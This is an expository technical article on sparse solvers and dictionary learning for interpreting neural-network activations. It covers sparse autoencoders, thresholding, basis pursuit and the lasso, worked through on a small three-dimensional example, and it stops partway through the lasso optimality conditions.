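# Convex and greedy sparse solvers: closed-form decomposition or optimization?

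## Two problems: finding the code and finding the dictionary

A sparse decomposition describes what a neural network represents internally. At each layer the network turns its input into a long list of numbers, and the decomposition rewrites that list as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large set of candidates, in the hope that a person can name each direction. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, usually find the directions by training a second, very simple network on the lists. Others use procedures that statisticians and signal-processing engineers developed in the 1990s or earlier, which are sometimes called "training-free". That label is hard to apply because a decomposition involves two problems, finding the directions and then finding the weights, and a method can involve training for one but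 not the other.

### Activations, features and superposition

An activation x is the list of d numbers that a network produces at one layer for one input. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a layer of a small language model with d = 512, one entry per neuron. Interpreting x one neuron at a time mostly fails because neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. One neuron in that model, for example, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

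The usual alternative is to look for directions. This approach assumes that a feature, meaning a property of the input such as being written in French, corresponds to a fixed direction in the d-dimensional space of activations, and that an activation is approximately a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this assumption as an approximation that holds in some settings. It cites evidence that simple linear classifiers can read many concepts off activations and that adding a direction to an activation can change behaviour in the expected way, but it also cites well-documented features that no single direction captures.

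Superposition is the further hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so with more features than that, some directions must overlap, and reading one feature picks up traces of others, an effect called interference. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on synthetic data and found that the networks pack features this way when the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

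A worked example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, shows why sparsity helps. The example stores two features, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, in a single number h = f1 − f2. A decoder that reads a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second is wrong only when both are present, which happens with probability p², or one input in ten thousand at p = 0.01. A linear decoder never explains more than half the variance of either feature, however small p becomes. Two features can therefore share one dimension, but only if they are rarely present together and the decoder is nonlinear.

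It is less certain that large language models actually use superposition, with more feature directions than dimensions. Shi and colleagues note that two features on perpendicular directions also produce polysemantic neurons if the directions sit at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, so polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. Barez and colleagues add that the methods described below can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Using more directions than dimensions is therefore a modelling decision supported by some evidence.

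### The model and its two unknowns

Place the candidate directions side by side as the columns of a matrix D, called the dictionary. Each column is an atom and has length 1. There are m atoms, and the dictionary is overcomplete when m is greater than d. Bricken and colleagues used between 512 and 131,072 atoms for their 512-dimensional activations. The model is then

x ≈ Dz,

where z is a vector of m coefficients, most of them zero. This z is the sparse code of x, and the set of atoms with nonzero coefficients is its support. (Many versions add a constant vector to the right-hand side. One can subtract it from x beforehand, so it changes nothing of substance.)

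In a toy model the experimenter can look up D, because the directions are parameters of the model. In a trained language model nobody knows D, and both factors on the right-hand side are unknown. O'Neill and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, separate the two tasks explicitly:

- Sparse inference, or sparse coding, takes one activation and a fixed dictionary and produces the code z. A procedure that does this is a sparse solver.
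- Dictionary learning takes a large collection of activations and produces D, usually along with all the codes.

Sparse coding needs a dictionary, and most dictionary-learning methods solve a sparse coding problem in their inner loop, alternating between updating the codes with D fixed and updating D with the codes fixed. But a good property of one task's solution does not carry over to the other's. A solver may return the best possible code for x in a given dictionary even if that dictionary is an arbitrary result of how it was built.

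Sparse coding makes sense for a single activation x, but a learned dictionary D is informative only when many activations have to share it. With just one activation, D could include x itself, rescaled to length 1, as an atom, and the code would have one nonzero entry and no error.

### A running example

The running example uses a dictionary small enough to check by hand. Let d = 3 and m = 4, and let the atoms be the coordinate directions e1 = (1,0,0), e2 = (0,1,0) and e3 = (0,0,1), and the diagonal d4 = (1,1,1)/√3. The activation is x = (1,1,0).

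The natural code is z = (1,1,0,0), that is, x = e1 + e2. It is not the only one. Four atoms in three dimensions leave one degree of freedom, and every exact code of x has the form

z = (1 − t/√3, 1 − t/√3, −t/√3, t)

for some number t. Setting t = 0 gives the natural code. Setting t = √3 gives z = (0, 0, −1, √3), which describes x as the diagonal with its third coordinate taken away. This also uses two atoms and also has no error. Any other t makes all four coefficients nonzero.

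Sparsity alone thus narrows an infinite family of codes to two, and choosing between them requires a further criterion. Requiring nonnegative coefficients, as most sparse autoencoders do, leaves only the natural code. Preferring the smaller sum of absolute coefficients also selects the natural code, whose sum is 2, against about 2.73 for the other. A solver that returns the other code has still solved the sparsest-code problem correctly, but if x was produced by adding e1 and e2, it has not recovered the code that generated x. Most guarantees in this literature concern either minimizing an objective or recovering the generating code, not both.

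### Why exact sparse coding is hard

Stated exactly, the sparse coding problem is to choose z so as to

minimize ‖x − Dz‖² subject to ‖z‖₀ ≤ k,

where the first expression is the squared length of the error and ‖z‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in z. In the running example with k = 2 the minimum is zero, and the two codes above attain it. With k = 1 the best choice is d4 with coefficient 2/√3, which leaves a squared error of 2/3, while e1 or e2 alone leaves 1.

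Once the support is fixed, the coefficients are easy to find by ordinary least squares. Choosing the support is the hard part. With 4,096 atoms and k = 32, both typical values for language-model work, there are about 10⁸⁰ possible supports, too many to try.

A large number of candidates does not prove that a problem is hard, since a clever method may skip most of them. *Sparse Approximate Solutions to Linear-Systems* (Natarajan, 1995) supplies a proof for a related problem, finding the code with the fewest nonzero entries whose error stays within a given tolerance. It shows that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no algorithm can solve every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The version above, with k fixed, is also NP-hard, because a fast method for it could solve Natarajan's problem by running with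 k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the error fell within the tolerance.

Natarajan's proof, as *Variable Selection is Hard* (2014) describes it, starts from an NP-hard puzzle. Given a collection of three-element subsets of some set, can one pick subsets that together contain each element exactly once? To turn this into sparse coding, make one column per subset, with equal entries in its three rows and zeros elsewhere, and let the target be the vector of all ones. With n rows, any exact combination needs at least n/3 columns, and exactly n/3 are enough only if the chosen subsets don't overlap. A solver that always found the sparsest code would therefore solve the puzzle. *Variable Selection is Hard* also proves that the problem remains hard even for an algorithm that may use more nonzero entries than necessary and fit less accurately.

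These are worst-case results about arbitrary matrices, so they do not imply that any particular dictionary is difficult, and the running example is not. Jokar and Pfetsch (2007), in *Exact and Approximate Sparse Solutions of Underdetermined Linear Equations*, solved small instances exactly using branch-and-cut, a systematic search that can rule out whole groups of supports at once. At the scale of language models, researchers use substitutes. Thresholding keeps the atoms that correlate most with x, basis pursuit replaces the count of nonzeros with the sum of absolute values, and orthogonal matching pursuit adds one atom at a time. Each is fast and provably gives the right answer under certain conditions on D.

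### Mutual coherence

The simplest such conditions use the mutual coherence of the dictionary, the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms:

μ = max |⟨di, dj⟩| over all pairs i ≠ j.

Since the atoms have length 1, μ lies between 0 (all atoms perpendicular) and 1 (two atoms coincide, up to sign). In the running example, the coordinate directions are perpendicular to each other and each has inner product 1/√3 with the diagonal, so μ = 1/√3, or about 0.58. This much overlap causes visible interference. The inner products of x with the four atoms are 1, 1, 0 and about 1.15, and the largest is with d4, which the natural code does not use.

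An overcomplete dictionary cannot have μ = 0. Shi and colleagues give the classical lower bound, due to Welch, which in the present notation is

μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

For four atoms in three dimensions this lower bound is 1/3, so the example is some way from the best possible arrangement. For 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions the bound is about 0.04, but dictionaries learned from data may have a much higher μ. Barez and colleagues list duplicated features, pairs of atoms pointing in nearly the same direction, among the standard defects of learned dictionaries. Because μ depends only on the most closely aligned pair, a single near-duplicate pushes it close to 1 however well the other atoms are spread out.

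### How a sparse autoencoder handles both problems

The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the standard tool for finding D in language models. It has two parts. The encoder computes a code from an activation in one step,

z = ReLU(Wx + b),

where W is a matrix with m rows, b is a vector of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then computes the reconstruction x̂ = Dz + c, with c a constant vector. The columns of the decoder matrix are the learned atoms.

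Training looks for values of W, b, D and c that make the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

small over a large set of activations. The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and the number λ sets how much it counts. Counting nonzeros directly would be closer to the goal, but the count is flat almost everywhere, so its slope gives gradient-based training nothing to follow. The atoms also need a fixed length. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, the network can shrink every coefficient and lengthen every atom to match, which lowers the penalty without making the code any sparser. Some later variants drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest encoder outputs.

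Training uses stochastic gradient descent, which starts from initial parameter values, typically random ones. At each step, it draws a small batch of activations, computes how the loss would respond to a slight change in each parameter, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations using Adam, a common refinement that adapts the step size for each parameter.

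One training run therefore yields answers to both problems. The decoder is the dictionary. The encoder stands in for a sparse solver, replacing a fresh search for each activation with a single matrix multiplication that is somewhat less accurate. O'Neill and Klindt call this amortised inference, since training does in advance the work that a solver would do input by input. Encoders and solvers are more alike than their different vocabularies suggest. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) equates SAE training with the one-layer case of LISTA, apart from a change of objective. LISTA is a network whose layers imitate the successive steps of an iterative sparse solver.

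Bricken and colleagues tried several classical dictionary-learning methods before settling on the SAE. They chose it because it scales to very large datasets and because the classical methods might be "too strong", finding features in the activations that the language model itself cannot access. To support the second reason, they note that exact sparse coding is NP-hard, so the model is certainly not doing it. That seems right about an exact solver, but the argument is weaker against the solvers people actually run, which are also fast approximations, though more elaborate than one layer of a network.

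### What counts as training

Separating the two problems makes it easier to see why current labels conflict. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) presents a method that builds its dictionary from stored activations, without gradient descent, and codes new activations by matching pursuit, a greedy solver. Yet the paper refers to training ITDAs and calls matching pursuit a method of "inference-time optimization", which makes finding the dictionary and finding the code both sound like fitting. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes ITDA as "training-light". Its own subtitle includes the phrase "Without Training Another Dictionary", although its method, independent component analysis, repeats an update on a million activations until most of its directions stop moving. Liu and Han probably use "training" to mean gradient-based dictionary training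 for each layer, which is all their abstract rules out.

Two other papers describe nearly the same arrangement, in which a solver replaces the encoder, but label it in opposite ways. O'Neill and Klindt assign "zero training FLOPs" (no arithmetic for training) to a solver that uses an existing dictionary. *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026), which uses sparse codes to compress a language model's stored attention data, pairs a solver with a dictionary learned by gradient descent and calls the result a "training-based hybrid approach". Both descriptions are accurate because the first refers to finding the code and the second to finding the dictionary.

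Someone choosing between these methods needs to know whether the output comes from a formula or an optimization, what, if anything, has been proved about it, and whether a second run with different starting values or the data in another order would return the same atoms. It is not yet clear whether the label "training-free" corresponds to particular answers, or whether determinism, guarantees and dependence on the starting point are a better way to classify the methods.

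## What "closed form" means, and where thresholding fits

If a formula gives an activation's sparse code, a researcher has no learning rate or stopping rule to choose and no seed to report. That is most of the appeal of calling a method "closed-form". But mathematicians disagree on what the phrase covers, and its looser uses include methods that have stopping rules and some that leave a choice open.

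### Three readings

Borwein and Crandall (2010), in *Closed Forms*, go through seven approaches to a definition and endorse none of them as final. They call the notion "community-varying and epoch-dependent". For sparse codes, three readings matter:

- An explicit expression. The answer is a finite expression in the data that uses only operations from an agreed list, such as arithmetic, roots, exponentials and logarithms.
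- A finite procedure. A recipe arrives at the exact answer after finitely many steps, leaving rounding aside.
- A unique output. The input alone determines the answer, so two people who solve the problem correctly get the same numbers whatever method they use.

Whether an expression counts as closed form depends on which operations are allowed. Chow, in *What is a closed-form number?*, starts from zero and allows addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, exponentials and logarithms. These produce e, π, the imaginary unit and every number expressible with roots of whole numbers. *Inexpressibility in Exp-Minus-Log* (2026) shows that a single operation, exp(x) − log(y), generates exactly the same numbers starting from 1.

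Borwein and Crandall prefer a longer list. The equation x + eˣ = 0, for example, has exactly one real solution, about −0.567. Chow conjectures that no expression his list allows equals this number, and he proves that this would follow from Schanuel's conjecture, a well-known unproved statement about exponentials. Borwein and Crandall accept −W(1) as an expression for the solution, where W, the Lambert function, is defined to solve equations of this kind. Software evaluates W as readily as a logarithm. So a problem can have a unique solution and still probably have no explicit expression under Chow's list.

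Sparse codes rarely need unusual functions, but they do need comparisons, which can mostly be written in closed form using arithmetic and square roots. The absolute value of u is √(u²), and the larger of u and 0 is (u + |u|)/2, so the ReLU in a sparse autoencoder has a closed form. The sign of u is u/|u|, which is undefined only at u = 0, when the two values being compared are equal.

This generous definition covers even exact sparse coding with at most k nonzero entries, which is NP-hard. For each possible support, one can write down the best coefficients and their error, then keep the support with the smallest error. This procedure is finite and can be written out as an explicit expression. The running example with k = 2 has only six supports to compare, but a dictionary for a language model has far too many. People who praise a closed form presumably mean a short one, but neither reading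 requires it to be short.

A finite procedure doesn't always give a unique output either, because one of its steps may be a random draw or a tie-break.

### Least squares is a formula and an optimization

Fix a support S and let D_S contain only its atoms. The best coefficients a minimize the squared error

‖x − D_S a‖².

At the minimum the error vector must be perpendicular to every chosen atom, because otherwise a small change in that atom's coefficient would shorten it. In symbols, D_Sᵀ(x − D_S a) = 0, and therefore

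a = (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹ D_Sᵀ x,

provided that no chosen atom is a combination of the others. In the running example, with x = (1,1,0), the support {e1, e2} gives coefficients 1 and 1 and no error. The support {e1, d4} gives 1/2 on e1 and √3/2 on d4. This reconstructs (1, 1/2, 1/2) and leaves a squared error of 1/2.

Gradient descent finds the same coefficients. The error is a bowl-shaped function of a with one lowest point, so small enough steps approach that point from any starting values, but never reach it exactly. Elimination, the standard school method for linear equations, reaches it exactly in a number of steps that depends only on the size of S. The same coefficients are thus the value of an explicit expression, the result of a finite procedure and the solution of an optimization problem. Whether something is "a formula or an optimization" is therefore often a badly posed question, because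 minimizing the squared error defines the answer and the formula is one way to compute it.

The formula fails for all four atoms at once, because four atoms in three dimensions are never independent and infinitely many codes have zero error. A further criterion has to choose among them. The traditional one is the smallest squared length ‖z‖², which also has an explicit answer, the minimum-norm solution:

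z = Dᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹x.

This code reproduces x because multiplying by D cancels the inverse. It is also the shortest exact code. Any other exact code differs from it by a nonzero vector n with Dn = 0, and n is perpendicular to every vector of the form Dᵀw. This code has that form, so by Pythagoras, adding n increases its length.

In the running example, DDᵀ is the identity matrix plus a matrix whose entries are all 1/3. Its inverse turns x into (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), and multiplying by Dᵀ gives

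z = (2/3, 2/3, −1/3, 1/√3).

Its squared length is 4/3, compared with 2 for the natural code (1,1,0,0). It is a closed form under all three readings, but it is useless as a sparse code because every atom is active. Squaring penalizes one large coefficient more than several small ones, so minimizing the squared length tends to spread x over all the atoms that overlap with it.

Suppose we run gradient descent on ‖x − Dz‖² for the same problem, using all four atoms. Starting from z = 0, it converges to the minimum-norm solution, because every step adds a vector of the form Dᵀw. Starting from (1,1,0,0), it does not move, because the error is already zero. The objective has many minimizers, and the starting point determines which one gradient descent reaches. The minimum-norm formula avoids this dependence by adding a criterion that only one code satisfies. Gradient descent would also reach the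 same code from any starting point if its objective included that criterion.

### Singular value decomposition: unique, but not finite

The singular value decomposition (SVD) factors any matrix A into UΣVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and Σ is diagonal with nonnegative entries, called the singular values. The SVD of a batch of activations, with their average subtracted, gives the directions along which they vary most. People often call the SVD closed-form, presumably because one line of code computes it and repeated runs give the same result.

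That line of code does not evaluate a formula of the familiar kind. The singular values of A are the square roots of the eigenvalues of AAᵀ, which are the factors by which AAᵀ stretches the vectors it does not turn. The eigenvalues of a d × d matrix are the roots of a polynomial of degree d. Up to degree four, there is a general formula for these roots in radicals, meaning one that uses only arithmetic and roots of numbers, but from degree five on there is none. Chow's example is 2x⁵ − 10x + 5 = 0, whose roots provably cannot be written in radicals. The roots of any degree-five polynomial are the eigenvalues of some 5 × 5 matrix, so a general formula in radicals for those eigenvalues would solve Chow's equation too. Restricting the problem to symmetric matrices such as AAᵀ does not help, because every polynomial with only real roots has the eigenvalues of some symmetric matrix as its roots,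 and some degree-five polynomials with five positive roots also cannot be solved in radicals.

This rules out a general formula, but a particular matrix can still have one. For the running dictionary, DDᵀ doubles d4 and leaves vectors perpendicular to it unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 2, 1 and 1, and the singular values of D are √2, 1 and 1. For activations with 512 entries, however, the characteristic polynomial of DDᵀ has degree 512.

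Software iterates instead. The simplest scheme, power iteration, repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by AAᵀ and rescales it to length 1. On the running dictionary, each multiplication doubles the part of the vector along d4 relative to the rest. Starting from e1, ten steps bring the vector within a tenth of a degree of d4, but no number of steps makes it exact. Production code uses faster schemes but also needs a stopping rule.

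We could still get an explicit expression by allowing more operations. Chow notes that elliptic, hypergeometric or theta functions let us write the roots of any polynomial in terms of its coefficients. He finds this unsatisfying, whereas Borwein and Crandall think it "increasingly perverse" to treat the root of a degree-five equation differently from that of a similar degree-four one. Nobody computes an SVD with such formulas, so the dispute has no practical bearing on it.

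The SVD owes its reputation to its unique output. The matrix determines the singular values completely, and it determines the singular vectors up to sign when no two singular values are equal. When two are equal, as the two 1s are here, any two perpendicular directions in the plane perpendicular to d4 are valid singular vectors, and the software's choice is arbitrary. Otherwise the iteration has one correct answer, up to sign, and anyone can check the result by multiplying the three factors back together. Advocates who call a method closed-form because it contains an SVD probably value this property, which is useful but unrelated to whether the method iterates.

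### Soft thresholding: the lasso without overlap

Sparse coding does have a short formula in one special case. Statisticians call the following problem the lasso:

minimize ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

It is the SAE training loss for a single activation with the dictionary held constant, apart from the factor ½, which only tidies the algebra. For a general dictionary the lasso needs an iterative solver. Suppose, however, that the atoms are orthonormal, meaning perpendicular to each other and of length 1, and that there are exactly d of them. Multiplying by Dᵀ then merely rotates or reflects the space and preserves every length. With c = Dᵀx, the vector of correlations between x and the atoms, the objective becomes a sum of separate terms, one for each coefficient:

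½(cᵢ − zᵢ)² + λ|zᵢ|.

One can now minimize each term on its own. For positive zᵢ the slope is zᵢ − cᵢ + λ, which vanishes at zᵢ = cᵢ − λ, and that value is positive only when cᵢ exceeds λ. Negative zᵢ gives the mirror image. When cᵢ lies between −λ and λ, the term increases in both directions away from zero, so zero is the minimum. Altogether,

zᵢ = sign(cᵢ) · max(|cᵢ| − λ, 0).

This is soft thresholding, which sets small correlations to zero and shrinks the others by λ. With d4 removed from the running dictionary and λ = 0.25, it codes x = (1,1,0) as (0.75, 0.75, 0). The support is right, but the penalty biases the coefficients toward zero.

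Penalizing the number of nonzeros directly is no harder when the atoms are orthonormal. If the penalty is λ per active atom, dropping atom i removes λ from the objective and adds cᵢ²/2 to the squared-error term, so the best code keeps the atom when |cᵢ| is greater than √(2λ). This rule, called hard thresholding, leaves the surviving coefficients unchanged. If the number of atoms is instead limited to k, the best code keeps the k correlations that are largest in magnitude. Sorting therefore solves a problem that is NP-hard in general, because all of the difficulty comes from overlap between atoms.

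What happens if one applies the same formula to an overcomplete dictionary anyway? As Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, point out, the result is still the exact solution of an optimization problem, namely

minimize ½‖z − Dᵀx‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

But this objective measures how close z is to the correlations, not how close Dz is to x. The two are equivalent when the atoms are orthonormal, but not when they overlap. In the full running example, the correlations are (1, 1, 0, 1.15), and soft thresholding at 0.25 gives roughly (0.75, 0.75, 0, 0.90). This code represents much of x twice, once through e1 and e2 and again through d4. Its lasso objective is about 0.81, while (0.75, 0.75, 0, 0) achieves 0.44. Soft thresholding therefore minimizes its own objective exactly but can be a poor solution to the lasso.

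### One-step thresholding with overlapping atoms

In a lecture on sparse optimization described by Borwein and Crandall, Steve Wright argued that when an exact solution is intractable, a simplifying assumption may yield a practical closed-form approximation. Among his reasons were that the data may be too poor to justify exactness and that simple solutions may be more robust. Thresholding with an overcomplete dictionary fits this description because it selects atoms as if they were orthogonal, then corrects the coefficients.

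*Compressed Sensing and Redundant Dictionaries* (Rauhut, Schnass and Vandergheynst) describes a two-stage version of thresholding. It computes the inner product of x with every atom and keeps the s atoms whose inner products are largest in absolute value. It then refits by least squares on those atoms alone, which removes the shrinkage and some of the double counting. *Why Gabor Frames?* (Bajwa, Calderbank and Jafarpour, 2010) analyses a variant called one-step thresholding, which keeps every atom whose correlation exceeds a cutoff instead of choosing s in advance. According to that paper, selecting the atoms takes on the order of md operations, against m³ + dm² for the lasso with a generic dictionary. For m = 4,096 atoms in d = 512 dimensions, that is about two million operations against nearly eighty billion, ignoring constant factors.

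When does the method find the true support? Suppose that x really is a combination of s atoms with coefficients zⱼ, and write |z|min and |z|max for the smallest and largest of their absolute values. The correlation of x with a true atom dᵢ is zᵢ plus interference from the other s − 1 true atoms. Each of these contributes at most μ|z|max, where μ is the mutual coherence, so

|⟨x, dᵢ⟩| ≥ |z|min − (s − 1)μ|z|max.

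An atom outside the support has no coefficient of its own, only interference from all s true atoms, so its correlation is at most

sμ|z|max.

Thresholding succeeds if the smallest possible value for a true atom exceeds the largest possible value for a false one. Rearranging gives

(2s − 1)μ < |z|min / |z|max.

Under the same condition, the true atoms are linearly independent, so the refit returns the exact coefficients. Rauhut and colleagues prove a sharper version that uses sums of the actual overlaps instead of multiples of the largest one. *Learning Simple Thresholded Features with Sparse Support Recovery* (2018) has a marginally stricter version, which requires 2sμ to be at most the ratio.

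If all the coefficients have the same size, the ratio on the right-hand side is 1 and the condition becomes s < ½(1 + 1/μ), which is the limit that Papyan and colleagues quote for basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit. For those slower solvers, the limit is the same whatever the sizes of the coefficients. Thresholding has a stricter limit when the sizes differ, because it works in one step and interference from a strong feature can exceed the whole signal of a weak one.

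This guarantee is narrow. Even for a dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions that reached the Welch bound, about 0.041, it would hold only up to s = 12 with equal coefficients, and only up to s = 2 if the weakest coefficient were a fifth of the strongest. Both are well below the 32 active atoms typical of language-model work. The guarantee is weaker still for real learned dictionaries, since a single pair of atoms with an inner product of 1/3 or more rules it out for every s above 1.

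The running example also lies outside the guarantee. With s = 2 and equal coefficients, the condition is 3μ < 1, but μ is 0.58. No rearrangement of the atoms would satisfy it, because the Welch bound requires μ to be at least 1/3.

The method does fail on this example. It selects d4 first, because e1 and e2 each contribute 1/√3 to d4's correlation with x, and those two atoms tie for second place. Whichever one the tie-break selects, the least-squares refit leaves a squared error of 1/2, as computed above for {e1, d4}, although the pair {e1, e2} would leave none. The method computes every correlation with x itself, so after selecting d4 it doesn't correct for the part of x that d4 already covers. Solvers that add one atom at a time make that correction.

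The tie matters for the three readings of "closed form". One-step thresholding is a finite procedure and, away from ties, an explicit expression. But for x = (1, 1, 0) it has no unique output without a convention such as "take the atom with the lower index", and then renumbering the atoms changes the code. Exact ties are rare in real activations, but near-ties probably are not. The method selects e1 for (1.001, 1, 0) and e2 for (1, 1.001, 0), so even though it is deterministic, it can give two almost identical activations different explanations. Soft thresholding has no such jumps, because a coefficient shrinks to zero before it disappears.

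### Beyond the worst case

The condition above is sufficient but not necessary. It assumes that every overlap is as large as the worst one and that all the interference has the same sign, but in a large dictionary much of the interference cancels. Shi and colleagues note that coherence arguments can certify only supports of size around √d, and that this limit does not apply to every recovery method.

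Bajwa and colleagues get past this barrier by measuring the cancellation. Alongside μ, they compute an average coherence. They average each atom's signed inner products with all the other atoms, then take the largest absolute value of these averages. If μ is around 1/√d and the average coherence is no more than about 1/d, thresholding recovers most sparse signals with up to roughly d/log d active atoms, as long as no coefficient is much weaker than the typical one. They verify these coherence conditions for Gabor frames, which are highly structured dictionaries made from shifted copies of one signal. The improvement requires the theorem to cover most supports instead of all of them, and the coefficients must still be of similar size. The result is attractive because anyone with a dictionary can quickly compute both coherences.

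*Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion for randomly generated codes. When the atoms overlap little and the nonzero coefficients do not vary widely, comparing each correlation with a fixed cutoff finds the support with high probability, so iterative solvers are unnecessary. The theorem also holds when each dictionary atom is slightly wrong, which matters because estimated atoms always have at least slight errors.

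In experiments by Rauhut and colleagues, thresholding recovered the correct support less often than basis pursuit or orthogonal matching pursuit, even though its test was easier. Its signals had only coefficients of 1 and −1, while the other two methods were tested on coefficients drawn from a normal distribution. The dictionary had 512 atoms in 256 dimensions, built from single spikes and cosine waves, with μ about 0.088. The researchers compressed each signal to between 64 and 224 random measurements and tested 100 signals per setting. The compression makes the task harder than coding a full activation, so the experiment is better evidence for the ranking of the methods than for any particular failure rate.

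### The encoder of a sparse autoencoder

If all coefficients must be nonnegative, soft thresholding reduces to max(cᵢ − λ, 0). Papyan and colleagues observe that this is a ReLU with an offset of −λ and use the identity to interpret each layer of an image-recognition network as a thresholding step. Likewise, an SAE encoder ReLU(Wx + b) with W = Dᵀ and every offset equal to −λ performs nonnegative soft thresholding. The variant that keeps the k largest outputs performs the selection step of one-step thresholding but omits the refit.

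Training usually moves the encoder away from this special case. The rows of W need not equal the atoms, and each atom gets its own offset. The trained encoder is still a closed form on all three readings, and a more convincing one than the SVD. Calling the encoding step closed-form is accurate, but it doesn't describe how W, b and D were obtained, which was by training from a random start on billions of activations.

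The extra freedom can help. In the running example, with W = Dᵀ, no common offset can switch off d4 while keeping e1 and e2, because d4 has the largest correlation. Giving d4 its own offset of −1.2 and the others an offset of zero produces the natural code (1,1,0,0) exactly. But when d4 is the only feature present, the encoder then misses it unless its coefficient exceeds 1.2. Training balances such errors across all activations, within limits that O'Neill and Klindt prove for one-pass encoders, whereas a solver can weigh the competing atoms separately for each activation.

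## Basis pursuit and the lasso: convex problems with a checkable optimum

Where one-step thresholding scores each atom separately, basis pursuit sets all the coefficients together. Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001), in *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, define it as the problem

minimize ‖z‖₁ subject to Dz = x.

Basis pursuit finds the code with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients among all those that reproduce x exactly. It differs from the minimum-norm problem only in using absolute values instead of squares, but this changes the solution a great deal. Chen and colleagues built a test signal from six atoms of a large dictionary. The minimum-norm code activated every atom that overlapped with any of the six, while basis pursuit recovered the correct six.

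In the running example the exact codes of x = (1,1,0) form a line with one free number t, and the sum of absolute coefficients along it is

2|1 − t/√3| + |t|/√3 + |t|.

This equals 2 at t = 0. It rises by about 0.42 per unit as t goes from 0 to √3, and by about 2.73 per unit as t moves below 0 or above √3. The minimum is therefore at t = 0, which is the natural code e1 + e2. The exact codes in this example lie on a line, which is easy to scan. With 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, they fill a space of 3,328 dimensions, and finding the minimum requires an optimization algorithm.

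### Basis pursuit as a linear program

A linear program minimizes a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. Absolute values are not linear, but there is a standard way around this. Write each coefficient as a difference zᵢ = uᵢ − vᵢ of two nonnegative numbers, and solve

minimize Σ(uᵢ + vᵢ) subject to Du − Dv = x, u ≥ 0, v ≥ 0.

At an optimum, uᵢ and vᵢ are never both positive, because lowering both by the same amount would leave zᵢ unchanged and reduce the sum. So uᵢ + vᵢ equals |zᵢ|, and the two problems have the same solutions. The running example becomes a program with eight variables and three equations. If the coefficients must be nonnegative, as in most sparse autoencoders, v is unnecessary and only four variables remain.

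Chen and colleagues call basis pursuit "an optimization principle, not an algorithm", because any linear programming method can solve it. The simplex method holds d independent atoms at a time and swaps one for another whenever the swap lowers the sum. With a rule to prevent cycling, and in exact arithmetic, it reaches an optimum after finitely many swaps, so basis pursuit has a closed form in the "finite procedure" sense. Interior-point methods keep every variable positive and only approach the optimum, though software can finish with a few simplex steps. Chen and colleagues used interior-point methods for their larger problems. For a signal with 8,192 entries and a wavelet dictionary, the linear program had 212,992 variables.

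Linear programming theory also explains why the answers are sparse: some optimal code has at most d nonzero coefficients. It will typically have exactly d unless x is an exact combination of fewer atoms. The running example needs only two because x is the sum of two atoms. A real activation with 768 entries almost certainly isn't an exact combination of a few dictionary atoms, so basis pursuit would use about 768, far too many for a person to read. In practice one has to allow some reconstruction error, as the lasso does.

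### Proving that a code is optimal

Someone who doesn't trust the solver can still check its answer. Take any vector w whose inner product with every atom lies between −1 and 1. Then for every exact code z,

⟨w, x⟩ = Σ zᵢ⟨w, dᵢ⟩ ≤ Σ |zᵢ|.

So ⟨w, x⟩ is a lower bound on the sum for every exact code. If an exact code attains this bound, no other exact code has a smaller sum, and w is an optimality certificate. Optimization textbooks call w a dual vector.

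For the running example, w = (1, 1, −0.5) works. Its inner products with the four atoms are 1, 1, −0.5 and about 0.87, all within the limits, and ⟨w, x⟩ = 2, which is the sum for e1 + e2. The same vector shows that no other code ties with it. A tie would require every active atom to have an inner product of exactly 1 or −1 with w, which leaves only e1 and e2, and they reproduce x in only one way. (The more obvious guess w = (1,1,0) is not allowed, because its inner product with d4 is about 1.15.)

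The check takes one multiplication by the dictionary, regardless of how z and w were found. Linear programming theory guarantees that every optimal code has such a certificate, and standard solvers return one along with the code. The exact sparse coding problem generally has no comparable check, because ruling out a sparser code can take as long as the original search.

### The lasso and its optimality conditions

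The lasso, which the previous section solved for perpendicular atoms, is the version of basis pursuit for noisy data:

minimize ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The user chooses λ, and the code depends on that choice. As λ shrinks to zero, the lasso turns into basis pursuit.

To find out when a code is optimal, let r = x − Dz be the error vector and change one coefficient zᵢ by a small amount h. The squared-error term changes by −h⟨dᵢ, r⟩, ignoring terms in h². If zᵢ is nonzero, the penalty changes by λh times the sign of zᵢ, and the two changes must cancel, since otherwise either a positive or a negative h would improve the code. If zᵢ is zero, the penalty rises by λ|h| in both directions, and this must outweigh any gain in fit. Hence

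⟨dᵢ, r⟩ = λ sign(zᵢ) for every active atom, and

|⟨dᵢ, r⟩| ≤ λ for every inactive atom.

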